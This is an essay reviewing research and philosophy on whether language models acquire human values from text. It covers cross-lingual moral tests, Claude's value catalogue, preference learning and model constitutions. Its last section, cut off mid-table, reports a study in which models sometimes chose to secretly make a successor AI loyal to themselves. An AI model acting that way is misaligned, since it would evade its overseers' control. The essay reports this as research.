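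This argument is harder to apply to value words. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but they still refer to beeches when they say "beech", partly because they defer to experts who can. Nobody defers to experts in this way about who is stingy. More importantly, someone can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, so a model's word "dignity" could refer to dignity even if everything the model produced about dignity was wrong.

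An optimist must therefore also claim that patterns of use carry knowledge. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that meanings consist in the relations between concepts, which language models clearly represent. This suggests an answer to the problem of the swapped columns. In a large body of text, admiration and resentment differ in so many ways that only one interpretation fits. For example, people imitate those they admire, name their children after them and put up statues of them.

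The pessimist can object that "imitate" and "statue" are just more words. They are, but a scholar with only a vanished people's letters can learn a lot about what they resented. However, she has felt resentment herself and may rely on this to understand the letters. The optimist seems right that text contains the pattern of people's values, but the scholar's example doesn't show that a reader with no feelings could understand that pattern as she does.

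### Can a library invent a name?

A library contains a great deal about human values but doesn't value anything. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines the view that language models are like libraries in this way, and pass on what people have written but have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

Lederman and Mahowald distinguish basic from derivative meaning. A biographer's sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" has basic meaning, and a photocopy of it has derivative meaning, even if the page blew into the photocopier by accident. Language models are harder to account for because they produce sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald respond with the example of a simple program that replaces the name in a sentence with another name. If it prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the sentence is new and false but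 still meaningful, because its words and structure both come from people. They think a model's new sentences can inherit meaning in a similar way, provided the model produces intelligible text because it learned from intelligible text.

Their next example is harder for the library view to explain. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person, and give true facts under the invented name. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so it can't have inherited this reference from the training text. The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a philosophical theory of the mind, a system has beliefs, desires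 and intentions if attributing them to the system explains its behaviour well. They conclude that anyone who gives this theory some credence should take such cases as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

Even if a model has desires in this sense, it doesn't follow that it has values, because inventing a name for Robespierre doesn't require anything like strong evaluation.

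### A hand and its glove

On the expressive theory, some of the text in a library is part of people's values as well as a record of them. If the sentence "Nobody who works full time should be poor" helped to settle what a woman values, then a page with that sentence on it contains part of that value. The same would be true of declarations of rights, sermons, and letters to newspapers about stingy employers. The expressive optimist infers that a system trained on text has access to part of people's values, whereas on the designative theory it has access only to the labels for them.

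Durt and colleagues give a similar account of language, though they are not optimistic about machine understanding. They think words help form feelings and thoughts, rather than representing inner states that were already complete. A speaker often begins a sentence with only a vague idea of where it is going, and each word limits what she can say next. They compare a language to a glove that has been shaped by the movements of many hands and now guides any hand that wears it. Text preserves much of that shape, which is why a model can recombine its patterns into writing that readers find meaningful.

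Durt and colleagues asked GPT-3 whether it had had any strange experiences during the Covid pandemic, and it gave a believable answer about anxiety and intrusive thoughts. People had written about the pandemic in these terms, and the terms may have helped them understand what they were going through. But the researchers conclude that the model itself is an empty glove, moved electronically. They add that models tend to produce common phrases, and therefore clichés. A model could therefore learn a cliché about dignity more easily than a careful thought about it.

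LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that nobody could reliably align an AI system's values with human ones without language. The argument starts from cases where one party acts for another, such as a grocer who picks out a customer's online order. The customer wants fresh food, and the grocer wants to get rid of old stock. It then runs roughly as follows:

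1. Such problems arise because one party lacks information, and not simply because the parties want different things. If the customer could see everything, she could set terms that left the grocer no room to cheat.
2. Getting an AI system to act on human values is a problem of the same kind.
3. The more complex the problem, the richer the communication it requires.
4. Language can convey information more precisely and flexibly than any other form of communication.
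5. So people need language to align values in complex situations.

LaCroix thinks behaviour is a poor substitute for language, because many aims could explain the same actions. A man who leaves no tip may be stingy or poor, or may come from a country where tips cause offence, but he could tell us which in one sentence. The weakest step in the argument is probably the claim that complete information would solve the problem, because a customer who sees the grocer choose a bruised apple still needs some way to make him put it back.

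LaCroix mainly treats language as a way to transfer information, as Locke did, but also says that it lets groups state norms, praise people who keep them, and hand down moral codes. An expressive theorist would expect these activities to help make values. The argument gives optimists who hold either theory a reason to look for values in language. But LaCroix claims only that language is necessary, so text might not be enough.

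### Thirst, and the right word

An expressive pessimist agrees that putting a value into words can be part of having it, but thinks that a text preserves only the words. When a man apologises to a friend, he regrets hurting her and risks her rejecting the apology, while a printed "sorry" involves neither the regret nor the risk. If Herder was right that concepts depend on feeling, a system without feelings might not fully understand the word either.

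Heylighen's account of where values come from explains why these stakes could matter. Living things have to keep themselves going, and natural selection has given them ways of telling what helps from what harms. A thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water, and even a bacterium changes direction when it senses less food. A river, by contrast, does nothing to refill itself in a drought. Language models produce answers for other people and stop if the electricity fails. Heylighen concludes that they have "acquired preferences" but no inherent values.

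However, Heylighen thinks that models absorb many human values from text. A model that has to complete "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose something like "morally wrong", because writers mostly express values that their readers accept. This is plausible for murder, but a model trained on text from a society that accepted slavery might well complete a sentence about slavery with a defence of it.

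Heylighen's theory also suits the designative pessimist better than the expressive one, because Heylighen holds that values began with living cells, long before words existed. The theory explains thirst better than it explains promise-keeping, which can lead people to act against their own survival.

Taylor's distinction between intrinsic rightness and success in a task is more directly about language. During training, the right next word is whatever the writer wrote, even if the writer was lying or careless. A woman trying to understand her own feeling rejects "anger" because it doesn't fit, but training pushes a model towards "anger" whenever that word comes next in the text. Prediction therefore looks like the task of the rat that chooses a door to get cheese.

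An optimist can reply that good writers usually choose words that fit, so a system that predicts their words well has to keep track of what makes a word fit. This is a reasonable account of what the system could learn, but it doesn't show that the system would care whether a word was right if a wrong one scored better.

### "How generous!"

Suppose a note reads only "How generous!" The writer might be thanking someone, mocking a small present, complaining about a wasteful one or quoting somebody else. If the words alone leave these four meanings equally likely, no reader can expect to guess right more than a quarter of the time.

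Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, proved a general version of this point. They start from an equation about uncertainty:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

M is the meaning the speaker intends, U is the utterance and C is the context. The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning for someone who has only the utterance. It equals the uncertainty that would remain if they also knew the context, plus the uncertainty the context would remove. For the note, the left side is 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to pick out one of four equally likely meanings. If anyone who had seen the present would know what the writer meant, the context supplies both bits.

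If there are n possible meanings, and p is the probability of recovering the right one from the utterance, their first theorem says that

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log(n − 1)

H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether a guess will be right. For the note, the highest p the formula allows is exactly 25%. A second theorem sets a similar limit for meanings that vary continuously, such as shades of colour, where a guess counts as right if it is close enough. Both limits apply to any system, however much text it was trained on, and to a person who sees only the note.

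Cheng and Cotterell tested the limits on six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. One test used Mandarin, whose speakers often leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, as in "Have chewing gum?" The models had to identify the pronoun in about 905,000 short lines from television subtitles, a fifth of which had dropped it. The theorem limited accuracy to about 93%. The models stayed below this limit and did little better than the 85% achievable by copying the pronoun if it was there and otherwise guessing "I". They also stayed below the limit for a game in which one player described a coloured chip to another. Larger models might come closer to the limits but could not exceed them.

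The theorems assume that the speaker and listener share a context, and that the speaker sends a single message, which the listener cannot ask about. The text-only system gets the message but none of the context, which includes any earlier conversation. Under these assumptions, the system can't recover what someone meant from an isolated utterance when the words leave it open. The theorems don't rule out learning more from a longer passage, which supplies some of the missing context, or limit what a system can learn about people in general. For example, someone who can't tell which of a hundred compliments were sarcastic may still learn that people resent stinginess.

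The model of communication also assumes that the speaker has a definite meaning and then encodes it, like Dummett's Morse code operator. An expressive theorist would accept this for talk about chewing gum and coloured chips. But if a woman finds out what she means only by finding the words, she had no complete meaning beforehand for a listener to recover, and it is not obvious how the theorems apply to her.

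### What nobody wrote down

Some gaps in text matter whichever theory is right, although the two theories describe them differently.

| What text leaves out | On a designative theory | On an expressive theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Unspoken concerns** | Values that exist but have no label in the text | Concerns that may still be partly unformed, or that people express only in what they do |
| **People who write little** | Their labels, and any values that only they hold | Some of the speeches, songs and arguments that help to make their values |
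| **Tone and gesture** | Clues to which reaction a word stands for | Part of the expression itself |

Heylighen thinks that most human values are implicit, so people rely on them without being able to state them. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and didn't think to mention that he also wanted to eat and to hug the people he loved. Writers leave out such things because readers already know them, but they still appear in text. People have told the story of Midas for centuries, for example, and it includes the wishes he left unstated.

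It is harder to make up for people who are missing from the text. Durt and colleagues point out that most languages are not written. Kesting (2025), in *Large Language Models, Parrots, and Children*, says that many Indigenous languages are unwritten and that 93% of the training text for GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, was in English. More English text would not show what a community says about honour in an unwritten language. A visitor's account might help, but it would describe the community's values in the visitor's words.

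Transcripts preserve spoken words, but they usually lose how people said them. "You shouldn't have" can be a real reproach or warm thanks for a present, and the speaker's face may be the only way to tell.

### Images, feedback and action

Current systems don't learn from text alone. Many also learn from images, people's ratings of their answers, and the results of actions such as running a program. Images provide some of what the octopus never saw, and ratings provide some of the reactions that Hobbes thought value words convey.

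Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argued in 2023 that a model's words can refer to things mainly because of human feedback, since the people who give it hold the model to a standard of truth. Lederman and Mahowald object that models seem to produce meaningful text even without feedback. But feedback could matter for values even if words refer without it, because a rater can mark down an answer that is intelligible but cruel.

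Feedback is also incomplete, because a rater can prefer one answer to another without giving her reason. Her choice, like the missing tip, has many possible explanations. Heylighen doubts that even a robot body would supply what an expressive pessimist thinks is missing, because a robot needs only electricity and isn't vulnerable in the way an organism is. A robot could learn from experience that people are hurt when it breaks a promise, without ever having needed anyone to keep a promise to it.

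## What do tests show about the values language models take from text?

Researchers can ask a language model about the same act in different languages or different words, and see whether its judgement changes. They can also catalogue the values it seems to express in conversation, and compare models before and after feedback training. These tests show which answers a model gives, but not whether it holds any values.

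### One excuse in five languages

If values don't depend on wording and a model has learned them, its verdicts in Arabic and English should largely agree. An expressive theorist, who thinks the words of a language help to make its speakers' values, would expect some differences, with the model's answers in Hindi resembling what Hindi speakers think. Random disagreement between languages would support neither theory.

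In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), Farid, Lin and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models in six languages. On dilemmas first written in English, the models' verdicts in English differed from those in Spanish 18% of the time and from those in Chinese 21% of the time. In one case, someone has stopped exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking herself. One model accepted this excuse in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, but rejected it in Arabic on the grounds that the trainer could no longer train people effectively.

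The differences did not bring the models closer to the speakers of each language. For one set of dilemmas, people in each language community supplied both the cases and the judgements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with those people, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

The most likely explanation is that the models were worse at Arabic and Hindi. Larger versions of Qwen3.5 did much better than small ones in exactly these two languages, although larger versions of Gemma 4 did not. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) reports similar trouble in stronger models. GPT-5.2's accuracy at judging values varied by 26 percentage points between languages. More detailed instructions reduced the range for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16 points to 11, so some of the variation probably came from misunderstanding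 the task.

Poor translation is a less convincing explanation, because the native dilemmas were not translated. Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, also found that machine translation into Polish preserved most of the moral content of about 50,000 social media posts. Programs that sort posts by moral theme did almost as well on the translations as on the originals. The translations were weaker on slang, vulgarity and culturally loaded expressions, and an expressive theorist would expect culturally loaded expressions to be hard to translate.

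Farid and colleagues also examined one model's explanations of its verdicts. The explanations appealed mainly to consequences in five languages and to duty in Hindi. Many of the prompts specified which ethical theory to apply, so the similarity across languages may partly come from the prompts rather than from a single moral outlook that the model expresses in several languages.

### Does "justice" transfer from Chinese to Russian?

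In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for shared values inside the models. They wrote dilemmas about twelve Chinese social values, such as harmony and patriotism, using topics from the newspaper *People's Daily*. In each dilemma, one option upholds the value and the other sacrifices it for a short-term or personal gain. They then translated the dilemmas from Chinese into five other languages.

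As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Xu and colleagues calculated the difference between the average hidden state for the options that upheld a value and the average for the options that sacrificed it. This difference is a direction that they could add to the hidden state while the model was answering. Directions calculated from the Chinese dilemmas also made models support the values more in the other five languages.

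A designative theorist would expect this if the model had learned a single value with six labels. However, the rejected option was always the selfish or short-sighted one, so the direction may stand for something like unselfishness. That could transfer between languages even if the model represented patriotism differently in each.

The choices of one model, Qwen3-8B, were also remarkably similar across languages. These figures are the probability, in percent, that it chose the option upholding the value:

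| Value | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 70 | 71 | 69 | 69 |
| Equality | 66 | 66 | 63 | 64 |
| Patriotism | 62 | 61 | 61 | 60 |
| Freedom | 55 | 58 | 56 | 57 |
| Average of all twelve | 63 | 63 | 62 | 62 |

The averages and the order of the values are nearly the same, as the designative theory would predict. The option upholding the value seems to have always been option A, so a preference for one letter could have affected all the averages equally, but it wouldn't explain why justice scored higher than freedom. A better objection is that only the language changed. The stories still came from Chinese news, and the translators had already chosen a Russian word for each Chinese one.

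Other models were less consistent. Xu and colleagues measured how far models agreed with the option upholding the value. Mistral-7B, an older model trained mainly on English, scored 64 in Chinese and 91 in Russian. This gap is unlikely to mean that it had absorbed Chinese values from Russian text but not from Chinese text.

### Paying an official for a permit

Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, predicted more specifically where languages should differ. Paying an official for a permit is plainly corrupt where officials are honest, but where nobody gets a permit without paying, people may find it excusable and may have written about it that way for generations. A model should then judge bribery differently in Danish and Bengali, but judge a lie to a friend the same way in both.

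Six leading models rated private matters and corrupt practices, such as bribery and tax evasion, from 1 to 5 in nine languages. When the question explicitly mentioned the corrupt practice, ratings differed no more between languages than they did for private matters. In a second study, some stories left the corruption unstated. Ratings of these stories differed more between languages than ratings of private matters did, and answers in Danish and Japanese tended to be stricter than those in Hindi and Bengali.

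Of these results, this one comes closest to what an expressive theorist would expect, but it is weak. Powdthavee's main planned comparison, between stories that left the corruption unstated and stories that made it explicit, was not statistically significant. Differences between languages reliably matched differences in how well countries' institutions work only after Powdthavee had seen the results and excluded Chinese. Hindi answers were also the most lenient, although Bengali had the worst corruption score. The differences between languages were small too, with a standard deviation of at most about a third of a point in the stories that left the corruption unstated.

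Powdthavee suggests that later training teaches models to recognise words for corruption and give the same answer in every language, which would hide differences learned from text. Even if this is right, the hidden differences need not be differences in values. A woman in Dhaka may value honesty as much as a woman in Copenhagen but excuse a bribe because she knows her neighbour had no other way to get his permit.

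### The same act in other words

Changing the wording within one language avoids the problem that models are more skilled in some languages than in others. On the designative theory, a model that has learned a value should give the same verdict on the same act unless the new words add information. Taylor would not expect every rewording to change the verdict either, because he thinks words can fit or fail to fit. So on either theory, a model that changes its verdict because of irrelevant words is evidence for the pessimists, who doubt that models can learn values from text alone.

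van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 stories from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. Another model rewrote the stories, and four models from 2024 and 2025 judged both versions. Small changes, such as a different time of day, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is hardly more than chance, since the models disagreed with themselves 4–13% of the time when they judged an identical story again. Rewriting the story from a different point of view or in a different style changed 24.3%.

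These rewrites also removed the forum's own vocabulary, and one version ended with "Am I at fault?" A guest who breaks a vase by accident is at fault, but she isn't an asshole. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore have been sensible answers to a different question, which would make the second figure weaker evidence that the models judged how a story was told rather than what the person did.

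Other changes are harder to defend. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes adding emotions to a story without changing the act. Pleasant emotions generally made the models more lenient, and unpleasant ones made them stricter. In up to 20% of cases, this made an unreasonable claim look better than a reasonable one. The people who judged the stories showed no such pattern. More capable models were less affected, so developers may be gradually removing this weakness.

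*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) found that small models endorsed an action 24% of the time when the question was phrased positively, but up to 100% of the time when it contained a negation. A model that endorses everything has probably misread the word "not", so its answers are weak evidence of its values. Commercial models' answers changed less with the phrasing, though the models agreed with one another less often when the question was negative.

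Changing one word can also alter people's moral judgments but barely affect models' ratings. People think campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners is much worse than campaigning to release wrongfully convicted ones. Models rated the two campaigns about equally, according to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025).

None of these studies replaced a thick value word with a neutral description, such as by changing "He was stingy with his brother" to "He gave his brother five pounds". *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) proposes a related test. Independent judges would first confirm that two versions of a story were morally equivalent, and researchers would then check whether a model's verdicts changed with the wording. Such a test would be difficult to run with "stingy". If Hobbes was right, the word also conveys the speaker's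 opinion, so a model that judges the man more harshly after reading it may just be accepting that opinion.

### Comforting or mocking a crying child

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) asked whether models need the word "morally" to make a moral judgement. They wrote pairs of phrases, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one, and had 14 small or medium-sized models complete sentences about them that ended in either "is morally" or just "is". Other pairs differed in prudence, manners, taste or quality of evidence.

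Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. To see which heads changed the verdict, the researchers copied the output of individual heads from one version of a sentence to the other. The same heads affected moral judgements in much the same way as judgements about rudeness or recklessness, with or without the word "morally". Removing them weakened the models' preference for the better act by a fifth to a quarter.

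By contrast, many of the internal features that had seemed to represent morality mostly detected the word "morally" and responded much less to what the sentence was about. Anyone who had tested only sentences containing the word could have wrongly concluded that these features represented the value itself.

The models therefore seem to have a general way of telling better from worse that does not depend on the word "morally". This fits a designative theory, Hobbes's in particular. But "mocking" is arguably a thick value word, so removing "morally" did not remove all the evaluation. The models had also learned to judge mockery from text in which people condemn it.

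### How Claude got 3,307 values

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, catalogued the values that Anthropic's assistant Claude expressed in real conversations. They began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, most of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. A Claude model removed conversations that mainly required facts, which left 308,210. The rest of the procedure went like this:

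1. The researchers defined a value as any normative consideration that appeared to influence an answer.
2. A Claude model read each conversation and named the values in the assistant's answers, using one to four words for each.
3. A program grouped similar names together, and a language model named the groups.
4. The researchers checked the groups and rewrote names that were unclear or inaccurate.

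This produced 3,307 values. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, "professionalism" in 22.9% and "transparency" in 17.4%. Only 1.4% of the conversations contained no values.

The definition is much broader than the ordinary idea of a value. In one test conversation, a user asked an assistant to shorten the name of a plastic pudding for a shop's website. The procedure found helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence in the answers. When the researchers looked only for values the assistant had explicitly stated, they found none.

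It is unclear whether the catalogue describes values Claude already had or creates them. Its count of 3,307 values depends on how they were named, since a procedure that merged "clarity" with "clear communication" would have found fewer. It has five main categories, including "practical" and "social" values, because the researchers asked the program for five.

But the names do seem to reflect real differences between answers. "Healthy boundaries" was especially common when people wanted advice about relationships, and "historical accuracy" when they asked about controversial events. However, the model that chose the names had access to the topic, so it may have used "healthy boundaries" because people often use this phrase about relationships, even if Claude's answers expressed the same concern for the user as they did elsewhere.

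Human reviewers approved the names in 98.8% of the 80 conversations they checked. They first thought of values they would have named themselves, then judged whether Claude's list covered them, which is easier than producing the same list independently. Huang and colleagues did not measure whether two reviewers would have agreed. They also acknowledge that if Claude writes a prayer for someone, "religious devotion" may describe the prayer rather than Claude.

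The catalogue therefore found patterns in Claude's answers, but naming them helped determine the boundaries between values. Locke said much the same of the name "murder". The catalogue doesn't support the stronger claim that words help to make values, because Claude had finished its answers before anyone named anything in them.

### Agreeing with honesty and choosing it

Both theories can accept that people often fail to live up to values they profess, but they differ over what professing a value does. On a designative theory, it reports something that was already there. An expressive theorist would expect a sincere statement to affect what the speaker does next, as when the woman who admits her envy stops bringing up the swimming pool.

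Xu and colleagues compared what Qwen3-8B agreed with to what it chose. Its agreement with the options that upheld a value averaged about 90, but it picked those options only about 62% of the time when it had to choose. This gap is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it looks, because someone can strongly agree that it is good both to visit a sick friend and to finish a report on time, yet have only one free evening. Picking an option in a story is also a kind of answer, so the test didn't compare what the model says with what it does.

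Huang and colleagues found that Claude stated its values most openly when it resisted what a user wanted. It strongly resisted in 3% of conversations, often because someone was trying to get harmful material, and tended to appeal to principles such as preventing harm. Its words matched its conduct in these cases. But if training had taught it both to refuse and to give a reason, the two would match even if the reason played no part in the refusal.

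A better way to test the expressive theory would be to ask a model to put a value into words, then check whether its later choices changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did something a little similar when they varied the format of their questions, for instance by asking for an explanation before the verdict. Verdicts in different structured formats matched only 67.6% of the time. However, they also moved the instructions in some formats, so the differences may have had nothing to do with explaining.

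### Before and after feedback

If models get their values from text, they should have those values before developers train them on people's ratings. Liga and colleagues tested each of their models before and after such further training and found the same general mechanisms for judging conduct in both versions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models learn to distinguish kinds of moral concern, much as people do, during their first training on text.

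These results support the optimists' claim that text contains much of the structure of human values. Feedback may still be important, because a model could distinguish cruelty from kindness before feedback but favour kindness only afterwards. Liga and colleagues also had the further-trained models complete plain text instead of answering in their usual chat format, which may have hidden some effects of that training.

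Claude's most common values certainly can't be attributed to text alone. Anthropic trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless, and "helpfulness" was the most common value in the catalogue. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the Qwen models supported freedom less than a Llama model did. The companies that made these models used different text and different later training, so either could be the reason.

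Farid and colleagues tried to trace one model's moral reasoning to its sources. They used OLMo-2, whose training text can be searched, and looked for phrases that appeared in both its answers and that text. Only about 3% of the words in its English answers matched, so the model was not simply copying. Most of the matching pages were in the same language as the answer, which is to be expected because a phrase in Chinese is unlikely to appear on a page in Spanish.

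These studies provide little evidence about what images add. Qwen3.5-27B, which did best in the tests by Farid and colleagues, can process images, while the runner-up, Llama-3.3-70B, works only with text. But the two also differ in age, size and training text. A fair comparison would need two models trained on the same text, only one of which had also been trained on images.

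## Should a system that learns values treat them as fixed before they are put into words?

Feedback training usually begins with a simple choice. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and train a second program, called a reward model, to give each answer a score, so that the answers people prefer tend to score higher. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. This is a form of preference learning, and it usually relies on the following formula:

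P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two answers, and e is about 2.718. The formula is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, people choose A 50% of the time. If A scores 1 point higher, they choose it 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, they choose it 88% of the time.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general version, in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βU). U is how good the person expects the option to be, and β is how reliably she picks the option with the higher U. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she nearly always chooses the option she expects to be best.

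Developers who use the formula to find out what people value assume that the scores exist before anyone asks the question. They treat the choice as an imperfect measurement of those scores, like a reading from wobbly scales.

### From 50% to 73%

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot about her brother, and raters compare an answer that advises her to lend him money with one that advises her to refuse. Suppose also that 50% of the raters prefer the advice to lend when her message says that he "is asking for money again", but 73% prefer it when the message says that he "has turned to me again". By the formula, the difference between the two answers' scores has gone from 0 to about 1, although the brother and the loan are the same.

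A designative theorist can say that the raters already had a view about what people owe their brothers, and that the wording disturbed their answers. The disturbance can't be the random noise that β measures, because if the two answers have equal scores, people choose each half the time whatever β is. The wording must have pushed them in one direction. The remedy is to ask in many wordings and average the results. If a third wording gave a difference of 0.5, the average of the three would also be 0.5, and the best estimate would be that 62% prefer lending.

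An expressive theorist can say that the raters cared about brothers and about savings but had no settled view about how to weigh them here, and that the words "has turned to me" helped them form one. In that case, the average of 0.5 may not describe anyone's value, and it would change if the researchers picked other wordings.

Both accounts fit the percentages. Developers would learn more by showing a rater both messages. If she says that "turned to me" made her forget that the brother gambles, the wording misled her. If she says the phrase reminded her what brothers are for, and she now prefers lending under either wording, the phrase may have revealed her view or helped to form it.

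### Equal, or impossible to compare?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to making preferences the target of training at all. A preference for A over B shows only that someone ranks A higher, and leaves out her reasons. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and sometimes fail to. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country where she would be comfortable but have no political freedom.

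If she is equally likely to choose either country, the formula gives the two equal scores. But if they really were equal, a small bonus, such as a free flight, should decide the matter. For many people it wouldn't, because they can't compare the two lives.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model of choice in which people judge the options by each of their values separately, then work out, if they can, how to trade the values off before deciding. This supports the expressive theory less than it seems to, because the values could be complete before the person starts weighing them. Words might still affect the weighing. If the emigrant hears somebody speak of "a country where your children can say what they think", that may settle her choice, though she already valued freedom.

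Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, such as the role of an assistant, rather than preferences. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel look for such standards in the norms of conversation (*In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). They point out that remarks can be good or bad in different ways. "It's raining" is a good answer if it is true, while "Seek out therapy immediately" is good advice if it serves an end that the listener has reason to pursue. The standards also vary between scientific discussion, democratic debate and creative work, so a single score for every answer hides these differences.

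Their categories become harder to apply when a chatbot tells a user, "That sounds more like envy than indignation." As an assertion, this is true or false. But if Taylor is right, accepting the word "envy" may also change what the user feels, so comparing it with what she felt beforehand is not a complete test. A cautious designer might have the chatbot ask whether "envy" fits.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

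Another approach is to ask people what they value and help them put it into words. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried this with 500 people chosen to represent the US population. Following Taylor's work on strong evaluation, they defined values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". If you are choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend, needing it to be open isn't a value, but wanting it to be quiet enough for a real conversation is closer to one.

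The study went like this:

1. Each participant picked one of three difficult messages to a chatbot. In one, a parent asked how to make a ten-year-old behave when he refused to do his homework.
2. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what a good reply should take into account. If he answered with a rule or a slogan, it could ask what good thing the rule protected, when he had lived by it, or whom he admired for doing so.
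3. GPT-4 turned his answers into a "values card", with a title and a list of things to pay attention to. He could edit it until he was satisfied.
4. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which someone moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser.
5. Where most of them agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from one value to the other for that kind of situation.

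The result was a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages that also counts indirect votes. If people think value A is wiser than value B, and value C is wiser than A, then C gains from the votes for A. Half the participants finished within 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card, including people who had started with a slogan. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had a fair place in the graph.

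The cards can distinguish values that share a name. One person may use "honesty" to mean watching for the limits of her evidence, while another uses it to mean noticing how his words could be misunderstood. Locke would have approved of this distinction, because he wanted people to say what idea they attached to a word.

Klingefjord and colleagues also report that people ended up with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. Either theory would predict this. The argument that the cards are hard to fake fits the designative theory better. It rests on the claim that only someone who has lived by a value knows what to pay attention to, and if that is true, the value came before the card.

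But GPT-4 wrote the cards, and people may accept a well-written description of themselves that doesn't quite fit. It also wrote the stories, with instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people one way or the other. Showing some participants the same story in reverse would be one way to test this. The study also didn't train a model on the graph it produced.

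### Whose suggestion was it?

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise both preference scores and plain-language lists of principles. If a student asks an assistant for the answers to a take-home exam, the principle "be helpful" doesn't settle whether to supply them, refuse so that he learns, or explain the ideas. Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value", which would record what a value is for and how it relates to other values, but they admit that such models are still mostly theoretical.

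They also note that when a system learns a user's values through a long conversation, it is hard to tell what she would have said unprompted from what the system suggested and she merely accepted. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further, arguing that people construct their preferences partly through these interactions. If developers aim only to satisfy the preferences people express, they can't distinguish a system that respects its users from one that has taught them to want what it provides.

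A system that suggests values to a user can get them wrong on either theory, but a designative theorist can describe the mistake more clearly, because the user had one value and the system recorded another. On an expressive theory, she may come to hold the suggested value sincerely, and there may have been no complete value beforehand to compare it with. Taylor would still say that some suggestions do not fit, but a user who is tired or flattered may not notice.

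### A constitution for Claude

Developers also write down the values they want a model to have. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in 2026, it said the document "both expresses and shapes who Claude is". The company uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude itself produces much of the training material, including conversations where the constitution is relevant, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers.

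Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, come close to Taylor's vocabulary. They suggest that Claude's commitment to safety and ethics may be "partly a matter of Claude’s choice and self-interpretation", and not just an existing fact about its nature. They also hope that Claude will find in the document "an articulation of who Claude already is". Both remarks could be true, though they seem to conflict, because a later model could recognise itself in the document as a result of Anthropic having trained it on the document. They chose the word "constitution" partly for its older sense, a person's basic make-up.

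A registrar's words make a couple married as soon as she says them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, by contrast, has no effect without training, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of it. Its words therefore seem more like a cause of Claude's values than a part of them. If Anthropic could have made Claude just as honest with ratings alone, the constitution's description of honesty was one possible cause of Claude's honesty, not part of what that honesty is.

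### Stories about well-behaved machines

Experiments show that text about AI systems can change how models behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in what they had read about AI. For two of them, about 1% of the training text consisted of invented articles, lectures and stories in which an AI system behaved badly or well. The researchers then asked each model what it would do in situations such as designing its own successor, where it could secretly make the new system loyal to itself. The figures show how often the models chose the bad option:

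| What the model had read about AI | Questions with matching invented texts | Questions with none |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
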